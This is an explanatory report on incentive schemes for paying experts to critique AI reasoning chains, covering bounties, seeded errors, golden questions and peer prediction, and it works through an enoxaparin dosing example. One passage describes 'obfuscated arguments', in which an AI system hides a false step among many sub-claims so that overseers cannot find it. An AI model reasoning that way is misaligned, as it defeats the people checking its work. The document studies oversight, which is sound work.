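# Paying domain experts to critique AI reasoning: incentives, markets and evidence

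## What it means to pay experts to critique AI reasoning

Paying experts to critique AI reasoning means paying qualified people, such as doctors, lawyers and mathematicians, to find and explain mistakes in the arguments that AI models write. When a model answers a hard question, it usually also produces a reasoning chain, which is a written, step-by-step account of how it reached the answer. In a critique, the expert explains where and why the chain goes wrong, or reports finding no error. A flat fee pays a careless critic as much as a careful one, so economists and computer scientists have looked for payment rules under which careful and honest critics earn more.

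Paying experts to critique AI reasoning is one approach to scalable oversight. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for methods that could let people evaluate AI outputs effectively even when direct checking is too difficult or costly for human experts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) sets a demanding target for such methods, which is that human feedback should be as good as the same person could give if they understood all of the AI system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. The difficulty is older than AI. The blogger yondonfu points out in *Supervising unreliable experts* that managers routinely oversee people who know more than they do, and that organizations cope through peer review, retrospectives and exercises in which colleagues deliberately attack a plan.

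A buyer who pays people to mark only the final answer will miss bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Recchia and colleagues had programmers read AI-written arguments about whether 648 solutions to programming problems worked. Every argument reached the correct verdict, but the programmers found problems in 323 of them. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) similarly argues that training with a reward for the outcome alone also rewards mistakes that happen to lead to the right answer, whereas feedback on each step shows where the error is.

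### Judging one step instead of the whole answer

An argument fails if any necessary step fails, so a critic can stop after finding one that does. A grader certifying the argument has to confirm every step, and an author has to choose the steps and get them all right.

Critiques save the most time for the judge, the person or AI system that reads the critique and decides whether the reasoning holds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of an AI-written legal contract several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to check against what the client wanted. If a critic points to a flaw in a few lines, a lawyer can read those lines and quickly decide whether the critic is right.

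*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a critique as a claim of error together with a witness. The witness is an object that certifies the error, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a wrong line of algebra, and that a judge can check against a short excerpt of the answer. Even when no available judge can confirm that a whole 50-page proof is valid, the same judges can often tell whether one line follows from the line before. A valid witness shows that the answer contains an error, but if the critics find no witness within their budget, the answer may still be wrong.

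Some writers doubt that checking takes little effort. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which deals with scientists who delegate work to AI agents, argues that a checker has to rebuild the chain of reasoning in their own head, trace each step against it and then decide whether any deviation is harmless. Someone who does the work themselves gains that understanding along the way. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) adds that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers with little effort, while somebody still has to check each paper separately. Both objections matter for the critic, who searches for the error, but much less for the judge, who starts after the search is over. Critics need to be paid mainly because they do most of the work, while the judge and the buyer get most of the benefit of the effort saved.

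Critics also cannot always point to a specific error. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) studies the lists of acceptable answers that language models write for automatic graders. These lists typically fail by leaving out acceptable answers, and reviewers tend to miss the omissions because they see no wrong item on the page. The Google DeepMind report discusses another difficulty, called obfuscated arguments, in which an AI system splits a claim into many smaller claims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which one. A critic may then be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to identify the false step.

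### A ten-step example

Suppose a hospital asks an AI model how much enoxaparin, an injected drug against blood clots, to give a woman of 78 who weighs 60 kg and has a clot in a deep vein of the leg. A blood test puts her creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, at 1.6 mg/dL. The model's reasoning chain runs as follows:

1. The patient has a deep-vein clot and needs an anticoagulant.
2. Enoxaparin is a standard treatment for such a clot.
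3. The kidneys clear enoxaparin from the body, so the dose depends on how well they work.
4. The drug's label sets the dose by creatinine clearance, which the Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates.
5. For this patient, (140 − 78) × 60 = 3,720, and 72 × 1.6 = 115.2.
6. Her creatinine clearance is therefore 3,720 ÷ 115.2, or about 32 mL/min.
7. A clearance between 30 and 50 mL/min counts as moderate impairment.
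8. The label recommends no dose change for moderate impairment.
9. The usual treatment dose is 1 mg per kg of body weight every 12 hours.
10. The patient should receive 60 mg every 12 hours.

The error is at step six. For women, the Cockcroft-Gault formula multiplies the result by 0.85, which lowers the estimate to 27 mL/min. The US label, reproduced in NDCList's *Enoxaparin Sodium Injection*, classes anything below 30 as severe impairment and specifies a reduced regimen. For a clot like this one, the reduced dose is 1 mg per kg once a day, so the model has recommended twice the right daily amount. Steps seven to ten carry the wrong number forward but add no new mistakes. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to write flawed solutions of this kind, with one unambiguous "first error" on which other experts would agree.

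A pharmacist who caught the slip could report it in free text. A structured critique puts the same report into fixed fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step at fault | 6 |
| Type of error | Missing factor in a formula |
| Explanation | The patient is a woman, and the calculation leaves out the factor of 0.85 |
| Severity | High: the corrected value falls below 30 mL/min, and the recommended daily dose is double the right one |
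| Evidence | Cockcroft-Gault formula; 32.3 × 0.85 = 27.4; dosing section of the label |
| Correction | 60 mg once a day |
| Confidence | 95% |

The judge can use the step number to find the error, and the buyer can use the error type to count how often a model makes the same kind of mistake. Severity depends on the case. Had the woman's creatinine been 1.0 mg/dL, the same omission would have produced 52 instead of 44 mL/min, but the dose would have been the same. With the evidence field, a judge with no medical training can look up the formula and redo one multiplication. *Glomerular Filtration Rate Assessment in Children*, a review of kidney tests, explains why the factor exists. The formula came from a 1973 study of 249 men, and the factor adjusts for women producing about 15% less creatinine. Once the truth is known, the buyer can score the expert's confidence figure and use the score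 to calculate payment.

Another expert might object to step four. According to *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care*, the Cockcroft-Gault formula is out of favour for routine estimates of kidney function and can overstate function in elderly patients, yet drug labels still depend on it. Preferring a newer equation is a defensible professional judgment, and checking the arithmetic can't settle it. A critic who tested only the ten written steps would also miss that the chain has no check for whether the patient is already bleeding, which would rule out the drug.

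### The parts of a critique market and the uses of its output

A critique market needs a buyer, critics, a judge, a payment rule and a method of resolution. "Market" here covers both a developer who pays a fixed fee per critique and an exchange where people bet on whether an answer is right. In the enoxaparin case, the buyer might be the company that sells the model to hospitals, the critics pharmacists, and the judge a senior pharmacist, a panel or another AI model. The payment rule sets payments based on reports and outcomes. Resolution is when and how the market settles what counts as true and pays out.

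Marro and colleagues show in detail one way to resolve critics' claims, although their critics are AI models that earn points instead of money. A critic may claim that the answer is wrong, that the question is ill-posed, or that the answer leaves out so much that nobody could check it within the budget. After an optional debate between the critic and the answer's defender, a panel of AI judges votes to uphold or reject the claim. A unanimous vote is final; otherwise the claim goes to human adjudicators, who see only that claim, its witness and the debate. If they cannot decide, the case is not scored. The designers of a market with real money would also have to decide whether to pay critics for unresolved claims. Paying nothing would discourage work on hard cases, while paying the full fee would encourage vague claims.

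Buyers can put the critiques to three uses:

- **Training.** Developers can reward a model for steps that critics accept. Recchia and colleagues describe one such collection, PRM800K, which holds 800,000 human labels on single steps of mathematical solutions.
- **Evaluation.** Critiques can show which model reasons better. Marro and colleagues used theirs to rank eight language models without any trusted answer key.
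- **Approval before use.** A hospital wants to know whether this particular dose is safe before a nurse gives the injection.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) draws a similar line between training and approval, describing the first as a feedback signal and the second as a mechanism that catches a model at the time of use. Training can tolerate scattered mistakes in individual critiques, but a bias that many critics share ends up in the model. In an example from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, tired or indifferent raters may fall back on assuming that longer answers are better, and training then produces longer answers. Approval depends on a single verdict, often a quick one, and if that verdict is wrong, averaging over many critics' work does little to help the patient.

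### What the buyer cannot see

Any payment rule has to allow for a buyer who cannot see how hard a critic worked or how skilled the critic is, and who often cannot tell whether the critique is right. *FindTheFlaws* illustrates all three problems, because Recchia and colleagues hired clinicians to assess an AI model's answers to 319 difficult medical exam questions and then compared the clinicians' assessments with the official answer key.

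Effort is hard to observe because a pharmacist who redid the arithmetic and one who skimmed the page can both report "no error found". The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned them that the model did badly on material of this kind. One clinician, who assessed every question, then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians, taken together, showed no significant change. The first clinician may have read more closely or simply become more suspicious. The researchers could tell that this clinician's judgments had improved only because they had an answer key.

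Credentials are a poor guide to skill. The other nine clinicians matched the answer key on between 51% and 59% of the questions they answered. A doctor who had not yet completed registration and a surgical resident tied for second place, ahead of most of the fully licensed doctors. Most of the nine answered only a few dozen questions, so chance alone could explain that spread, and even a buyer with the key would have needed many more questions to rank them.

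Often no one can say who is right. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether both clinicians had erred, the official answer was wrong, or British-trained doctors and an American exam follow different standards. They had the same problem with a separate set of AI-written arguments about surgery. Two medically trained reviewers checked 2,383 sentences, and only one reviewer saw a problem in 479 of them, a fifth of the total.

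Simple payment rules do not reliably reward careful critique. An hourly wage pays for time, but the buyer cannot verify how the critic used it. A bonus for each error the judge upholds encourages critics to file every doubtful objection they can think of, and it pays nothing to a critic who studies a sound argument for an hour and truthfully reports that it is sound.

### Where the idea comes from

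The idea of a market in expert critiques of AI reasoning combines several lines of work that developed mostly separately, and it has no single standard proposal.

Much of the theory comes from research on incentives for explanations. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) observe that economists have long known how to pay people for honest probabilities but had no mechanism that paid for the reasons behind them, although writing out reasons takes time and effort. Their model has a principal who wants information (the buyer), experts who hold it (the critics) and a supervisor who reads the experts' reports (the judge). Their "deliberation mechanism" pays each expert for improving the supervisor's forecast. They compare it to Evan Hubinger's "AI safety via market making" (2020), a proposal in which an AI system tries to shift a person's belief as far as it can.

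Companies in the expert-feedback industry already recruit qualified people to assess AI output for developers and researchers. One of them, Surge AI, found two programmers to review each program in *FindTheFlaws*.

An earlier, simpler proposal on an online forum concerned arguments written by people. One contributor suggested paying outside experts, including prominent sceptics of AI risk, to spend a few hours or days answering a particular article point by point. The contributor complained that critics often skip the arguments their readers most want them to address. A paid commission would specify which claims the critic has to answer. One reply suggested publishing the reviews and finishing them within a month instead of a year.

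### Where a computer can check the steps

Paid critics have least to offer where a machine can check every step. In formalized mathematics, the author writes a proof in a programming language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms and what came before. The advantage, according to *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, is that "a proof checker cannot be flattered".

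On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that this is far more than any person could check. Lean's users certified the proof within a day, and the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

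- The statement is the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is that same statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026) logged some of these checks at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The checks did not depend on how carefully a referee read the proof. The kernel accepted all 175,187 modules of the code, and one independent checker finished the full proof in about 28 minutes.

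Six weeks earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and it withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two relied. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code, according to the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean's kernel would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign, but without Lean code, someone had to find the error.

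After a proof is formalized, experts still have to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 do not state the paper's main theorem in that code. One of those papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. The formal statement is harder to check for the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalized in October 2026. That statement rests on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed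 to have carefully checked those for the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

Outside mathematics, a computer can check much less of an argument. A few lines of code could redo step six of the enoxaparin chain and find the missing factor, but a clinician still has to judge whether Cockcroft-Gault is the right formula for a 78-year-old woman and whether she should have enoxaparin at all.

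## Theory: paying critics when some errors are known in advance

When no program can check an argument, a buyer has to pay someone to read it, and the payment rule determines what that person gains by reading carefully. Four rules cover most arrangements:

| Payment rule | What it rewards | What a careless critic can do | Pay for a correct "no error found" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Hours reported | Leave the page open | Yes |
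| Fee per critique | Critiques finished | Skim and report "no error found" | Yes |
| Bounty per confirmed error | Objections the judge upholds | File every doubtful objection | No |
| Base fee with a bonus | Taking the job, plus whatever the bonus measures | Do only what the bonus requires | Yes, through the base fee |

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) point out that pay per task tempts workers to rush, because they earn more by working faster. Hourly pay removes that temptation, but the agencies that supply the workers may set quotas that bring it back.

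### When a doubt is worth reporting

Suppose the buyer pays a critic R for each error the judge confirms and charges P for each claim the judge rejects. A critic who believes the judge will confirm a claim with probability p expects to gain

pR − (1 − p)P

by reporting it, and nothing by staying silent. Reporting therefore pays when p is greater than P/(R + P). With R = $50 and P = $10, the threshold is 10/60, or about 17%. A critic who is 30% confident expects to gain $8 by reporting, while one who is 10% confident expects to lose $4. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so it pays to report every doubt, however faint. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the same incentive in tests of AI models, where marking answers only right or wrong rewards guessing. Among the influential evaluations it reviews, it found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

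The buyer can choose the threshold by adjusting the penalty. For a threshold of 50%, the penalty must equal the reward, and for 80% it must be four times the reward, or $200. The right threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and missed errors do. A pharmacist can dismiss a false alarm about the enoxaparin dose in a few minutes, while a missed error could make the patient bleed, so a hospital would want a low threshold.

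The critic's confidence p is the probability that the judge will uphold the objection, which may differ from the probability that the objection is correct. Suppose the judge upholds 90% of correct objections and 10% of mistaken ones. With the same $50 reward and $10 penalty, a critic should then report any error they think is at least 8% likely to be real. If the judge upholds more than one in six mistaken objections, every doubt is worth reporting. The time needed to write the critique raises the threshold instead. Five minutes of work at $111 an hour, a rate from the expert-feedback industry, costs $9.25 and moves the original threshold from 17% to 32%.

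### What a pure bounty has to cost

The reporting threshold leaves out the time spent reading, which is usually the larger cost. If a chain takes 40 minutes to read, a critic at $111 an hour spends $74 worth of time on it. If 20% of chains contain an error and the critic finds 70% of those, the critic earns a bounty on 14% of chains and needs about $529 per bounty ($74 ÷ 0.14) to break even.

Over 100 chains, the critic does $7,400 worth of reading and collects 14 bounties. Six more chains contain errors that the critic misses. The other 80 are sound, and the critic earns nothing for reading them and finding no error. When no error is reported in a chain, the buyer cannot tell whether someone read it and found it sound or nobody read it, which is what a hospital most needs to know when deciding whether to use an answer.

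Income from a bounty is also erratic. A critic who reads ten chains, which takes almost seven hours, has a 22% chance of earning nothing. The required bounty rises as AI models improve. If only 5% of chains contained an error, it would be about $2,114. A large bounty lowers the reporting threshold. With a $529 reward and a $10 penalty, a critic should report anything they think has at least a 2% chance of being upheld. To keep the threshold at 17%, the buyer would have to raise the penalty to $106.

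A base fee makes income steadier. If the buyer guaranteed $50 per chain, a bounty of $171 would cover the remaining $24. But someone who took the $50 and read nothing would come out $50 ahead of a careful critic, who breaks even. A base fee therefore works only if the buyer can detect skipped chains.

### Planting errors to test the critic

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) describes a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for each mismatch he reports, Bob can report one without counting. He can also collect a bonus for reporting "no mismatch" without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

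In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others she pays him only if he reports none. Unless Bob counts the till, he does not know which report will get him paid.

The two payments must be the right sizes, or Bob could do better by guessing the more common answer than by counting. Suppose Bob values the effort of counting at one unit of money, and Ann leaves the till alone with probability μ. Following a formula from Rahman's formal model, she pays 1/μ for a correct "no mismatch" and 1/(1 − μ) for a correct "mismatch". If she takes money one night in five, these payments are 1.25 and 5 units. Without counting, Bob expects one unit whether he always reports "no mismatch" (0.8 × 1.25) or always reports "mismatch" (0.2 × 5). If he counts, he always earns a payment, which averages two units,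 or one after subtracting his effort. Raising both payments slightly makes counting his best choice.

Rahman's examples of this arrangement include the US Transportation Security Administration, which superimposes images of bombs on the screens of airport baggage inspectors, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which mixes in images whose quality is already known.

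A buyer of critiques can do the same with seeded errors, but cannot copy Ann's contract exactly. Ann assumes that any till she left alone is correct. If a waiter had stolen from it, Bob would lose his wage for reporting the theft. AI reasoning contains many errors that nobody planted, so the buyer also needs some chains of reasoning that experts have confirmed as sound. Only these and the seeded chains should count toward the critic's test score.

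Suppose a batch contains 20 chains, of which four have seeded errors, four are known to be sound and twelve are chains the buyer wants reviewed. The critic receives one payment for the batch if they name the faulty step in at least two of the seeded chains and raise no objection to the four sound ones. A careful critic who finds 70% of errors and never faults a sound chain will pass 92% of the time. The time needed to read the batch is worth $1,480, so to cover that on average the payment must be about $1,615, or $135 for each of the twelve chains under review. The pure bounty cost the buyer only $74 per chain on average. The extra money buys a paid reading of every chain, including the sound ones, and a critic who reports "no error found" throughout earns nothing.

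The critic can still gain by skipping some of the chains. Skipping a fifth of them at random saves $296 of time and still gives a 77% chance of passing, which leaves the critic $62 better off than a fully careful one. The buyer can prevent this by raising the pass mark to three of the four seeded errors, but a careful critic would then fail 35% of the time, and the payment would have to rise to about $2,271 to compensate. A base fee would give some pay to a careful critic who fails by bad luck, but it could not replace any of the bonus, because a critic who reads nothing would collect it too.

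### Contracts when effort is hidden

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The buyer (the principal) cannot observe how hard the critic (the agent) works, and sees only a noisy signal such as a test score. The buyer offers a contract that ties pay to this signal, and the critic then chooses the effort that best balances expected pay against the burden of the work. The buyer has to design the contract with that choice in mind, and must offer enough for the critic to accept the job.

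*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which share several authors, apply this model to people who label data for AI companies. In both studies, annotators compare two AI answers and pick the better one, a much simpler job than critiquing a reasoning chain.

In the first paper, an annotator judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that each further improvement in η takes at least as much effort as the last and adds no more value for the buyer than the last did. Their results also depend on the assumption that annotators dislike risk. If annotators cared only about average pay, a bonus proportional to their test score would give the buyer the ideal outcome however few items the buyer checked. Because annotators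 who dislike risk want compensation for the chance of an unlucky score, the buyer saves money by making the test more accurate.

The usual test is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. The annotator and the expert agree with probability (1 + cη)/2, where η is 1 for a fully careful annotator and 0 for one who flips coins, and c is larger when both have strong preferences for the same answers. If the expert and a careful annotator would each choose the same answer 90% of the time, c is 0.64 and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 82% of the time, compared with 50% for one who flips coins. If the pair is a close call and each would choose that answer only 60% of the time, c falls to 0.04 and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert just 52% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from coin flipping.

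Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many checks an expert would need to make on four existing datasets. Even under the most favourable assumptions, three of the datasets required 100 to 500 checked pairs per annotator to keep the risk of misjudging the annotator reasonably low. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week and is assessed weekly, the expert has to check several hundred of them. A company that could afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to assess the experts.

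The researchers propose self-consistency monitoring, which means giving annotators some pairs twice and checking whether they choose the same answer. Careful annotators might match their earlier answers 99% of the time, while those who choose at random would match 50% of the time. In calculations on two of the datasets, this method beat the best possible expert check across a wide range of sample sizes, and its advantage was greatest where most pairs were close calls.

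Self-consistency would work badly for critiques. The model assumes that careless people answer at random, but a careless critic can be perfectly consistent by reporting "no error found" every time. A careful critic who has spent 40 minutes on a chain of reasoning may also remember it, and a critic with a mistaken belief about kidney function will repeat the mistake.

Both papers compare two ways of turning a test score into pay. A bonus contract pays a base salary plus a fixed bonus for passing, while a linear contract pays in proportion to the average score. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how far the buyer's payoff falls short of what it would be if the buyer could see effort directly. With n checked items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/(I × n) under a linear contract and 1/√(I × n × log n) under a bonus contract, where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one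 checked item reveals about effort. If these rates held exactly, a buyer who checks 100 items could halve the shortfall by checking 200 under a linear contract, but would need to check about 320 under a bonus contract. The researchers also prove that no contract can shrink the shortfall faster than a linear one.

The bonus contract does worse because annotators respond to the pass mark. As the test becomes more accurate, they can ease off until they are just above the mark, where luck still decides some cases, as the critic who skipped a fifth of the chains did. Earlier research found that the shortfall under bonus contracts shrinks exponentially, but it assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort. According to Liu, Cai and colleagues, bonus contracts do have the advantage that a pass mark gives the buyer clearer control over how much effort annotators choose.

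The quality of the test matters as well as its length. In the model, I equals c²/(1 − c²η²), where η is the effort the buyer wants. At η = 0.9, an expert check with c = 0.64 provides about a seventh as much information as a repeated item on which careful annotators match 99% of the time. Under a linear contract, the buyer would need about seven times as many expert checks to do equally well.

### Golden questions

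A golden question is an item with a known answer that the buyer mixes in with the ordinary work, and a seeded error is one example. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) uses "spot-checking" to mean paying people according to their accuracy on a small share of such items. It also notes that an expert's answer to one item may cost much more than several ordinary workers' answers.

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two requirements for golden questions from their version of the model. The answer has to be nearly certain, because otherwise a thoughtful person may fail and a guesser may pass. The question also has to look like the rest of the work, or annotators will save their effort for the golden questions. The missing factor of 0.85 in the enoxaparin chain meets the first requirement, but the choice of the Cockcroft-Gault formula does not, because competent pharmacists could disagree about it.

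To find suitable questions cheaply, the researchers used a reward model, which is an AI model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They selected the pairs of answers on which the model was most confident. On most of the six datasets, the model matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. The researchers suggest that human experts then screen the selected pairs.

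They tested the idea with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each annotator picked the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the annotators, the golden questions looked like the others. For the rest, the same two questions included an instruction to choose a particular response.

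Annotators who passed the disguised questions were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With the obvious instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions separated accurate from inaccurate annotators somewhat better, although the groups were small and each pair counted for 14 percentage points of an annotator's score. The researchers offered everyone the same bonus, so they could not test whether it made anyone more careful.

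Hettiachchi and colleagues provide some evidence on that point. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to draw boxes around all the faces in an image, a task that resembles a search for errors because workers do not know in advance how many there are. The researchers scored the boxes from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. Workers with no golden questions averaged 73.7. Those who saw their mistakes immediately after each golden question averaged 75.5 when warned that they would lose future tasks if their work was poor. Replacing the warning with a bonus for good work produced 74.7, which was not significantly different. The highest average, 79.3, came from combining bonuses, extra tests after a failure, exclusion after repeated failures and a running display of the worker's accuracy. Some of the benefit of golden questions may therefore come from feedback and the prospect of losing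 work.

### How seeded errors fail

Seeded errors lose much of their value if critics can recognize them. In the batch of 20, a critic who could pick out the eight test chains could skip the other twelve, saving eight hours, and still collect the payment. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in that let workers pool information to identify likely golden questions. It works because buyers have a limited supply of these questions, even when they randomize them or generate them by computer. In the trial, workers spent longer on the flagged items but did not neglect the rest, so overall quality rose. But those were small online tasks, and skipping a 40-minute chain saves far more time. The person who plants the errors can also collude with the critic. Rahman acknowledges that his contract fails if the worker tells the monitor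 about the owner's secret instructions.

Critics may also learn to find only the kind of error the buyer plants. If every seeded error is a slip in a formula, a critic might spend ten minutes redoing the arithmetic and skip the other 30 minutes of reading, saving $55.50 per chain and still passing the test. That critic would catch the missing factor in the enoxaparin chain but could easily overlook the lack of any check for bleeding. The buyer can reduce this risk by reusing real mistakes made by AI models and by paying a separate bounty for errors nobody planted. But omissions and poor professional judgment are hard to plant because experts often disagree about them, so seeded tests will tend to favour critics who are good at finding errors that are easy to prove.

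Bonuses can also discourage work on hard cases. A chain that takes three hours to read costs the critic $333 of time. If the chance of earning the $529 bounty is still 14%, the expected income is only $74, so a critic who can choose will skip that chain. The model of Liu, Wang and colleagues cannot represent this behaviour because it assumes annotators are equally likely to be careful on every item.

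Paying more for harder items made the work worse in the face-labelling study. Images contained one to 14 faces, and accuracy fell as the number rose. Hettiachchi and colleagues first set the price of each image in proportion to its number of faces. Workers went for the larger, better-paid images first, and the average score dropped from 73.7 to 69.1. The researchers then guaranteed only four cents per image and paid the rest afterwards for each face labelled correctly, which is close to a pure bounty. The score fell to 59.5. They suspect that workers were unwilling to put much effort into a task with such a low advertised price. Experts with a contract may be more trusting than online workers paid a few cents, but the buyer can avoid the problem by assigning chains to critics and guaranteeing a fee based on the expected reading time.

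The principal-agent model also exaggerates how readily people shirk. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues varied how closely a company monitored its employees during their normal work (*Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, 2002). Many employees cheated more when monitoring fell, roughly as the model predicts, but a substantial share did not change their behaviour. The difference was related to how well employees felt the company treated them. A buyer who often tests every critic will spend part of the budget testing people who would have worked carefully anyway.

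### Credentials or a track record

Seeded errors can also help a buyer decide whom to hire. A credential, such as a medical licence, costs almost nothing to check and shows that the critic once learned the subject. But it is weak evidence of how well they find errors in AI reasoning, as the clinicians' results in *FindTheFlaws* suggested. It also gives the critic no incentive to read carefully, because they keep it either way.

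Measured accuracy is more informative but expensive to establish. Suppose a buyer wants to distinguish critics who find 70% of errors from those who find 50%, while accepting about a 5% chance of hiring a weaker critic and a 20% chance of rejecting a stronger one. The buyer would need to test each candidate on about 37 seeded errors. At 40 minutes per error, the test would last almost 25 hours and cost about $2,700. Picking the better of two short answers takes far less time, so a track record for that kind of work is much cheaper to build.

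A critic's track record is also unreliable if the answer key contains errors. In *FindTheFlaws*, both clinicians rejected some of the official exam answers. If any of those answers were wrong, a buyer who used those questions as golden questions would penalize doctors for answering correctly. The buyer can avoid this by planting only errors on which several experts agree, but this leaves out the disputed cases that may need expert judgment most.

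A good score at the start does not guarantee careful work later. All the workers in the face-labelling study had already passed a quality check for that type of task. When Hettiachchi and colleagues put all the golden questions at the beginning, accuracy declined as people worked, but it held steady when the questions kept appearing. The researchers were able to make the questions less frequent over time, so someone who completed 100 images would see 11 golden questions instead of 20.

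For long reasoning chains, a buyer could use credentials to decide who may apply, then track how well each critic catches errors seeded in their paid work. This spreads the cost of testing over months and gives critics a continuing reason to be careful, since their future work depends on their score. In the early months, though, the buyer would have little more than credentials to judge critics by.

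*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, for a broad group of payment schemes that also compare critics' reports with one another, the comparison does not reduce the share of items the buyer must check and can increase it. Comparing reports is therefore most useful to a buyer who has no known answers.

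## Theory: paying critics by comparing their reports

A buyer who doesn't know the right answers can have several critics read the same chain of reasoning separately and pay each one based on how their report compares with the others'. Economists call this peer prediction. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 versions of the idea and advises against all of them when the buyer can check reports against the truth, because comparison makes each critic's pay depend on what the others do.

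### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest version pays two critics whenever they agree. Suppose 20% of chains are flawed, and a critic who reads carefully flags 70% of the flawed chains and 10% of the sound ones. Two honest critics then agree on 58% of flawed chains (both flag 49% and both miss 9%) and 82% of sound ones, or 77.2% overall. Two critics who always report "no flaw" without reading agree 100% of the time, so they are paid more often than the honest critics.

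Even if the other critic is honest, a critic paid for agreement does slightly better by reporting "no flaw" after finding one. When a careful critic finds a flaw, the chance that a careful colleague has flagged the same chain is only 48%, because some findings are false alarms and each critic misses 30% of the real flaws. A critic who always reports "no flaw" will agree with an honest colleague 78% of the time, slightly more often than a second honest critic would.

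Paying critics for agreement discourages them most from reporting unusual findings. Lehmann describes a game in which two players earn a reward if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the other player will, should just write "lynx". Likewise, a pharmacist who notices that the enoxaparin chain includes no check for bleeding would not report the omission if other pharmacists seemed likely to miss it. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) models people who see a graded signal, such as the quality of an essay, but can report only "high" or "low". When they are paid for agreeing, they typically drift towards all giving the same report and then continue to give it.

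### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

The usual correction, which *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) develops in a general form, uses the fact that critics read many chains. Two critics' reports on different chains can agree only because of how often each of them raises a flag. The buyer therefore pays for

agreement on the same chain − agreement on different chains.

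A careful critic flags 22% of all chains, so honest reports from two such critics on different chains match 0.22² + 0.78² = 65.7% of the time. Their score is their agreement rate on the same chain minus this rate, or 0.772 − 0.657 = 0.115. Two critics who always report "no flaw" score 1 − 1 = 0, and anyone who flags at random also scores 0.

Critics now gain by reporting the flaws they find. When a critic finds a flaw, the chance that an honest colleague flagged the same chain is 48%, compared with 22% for any other chain. Flagging the chain adds 0.26 to the critic's expected score, and keeping quiet subtracts 0.26. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no critic gains by changing strategy alone.

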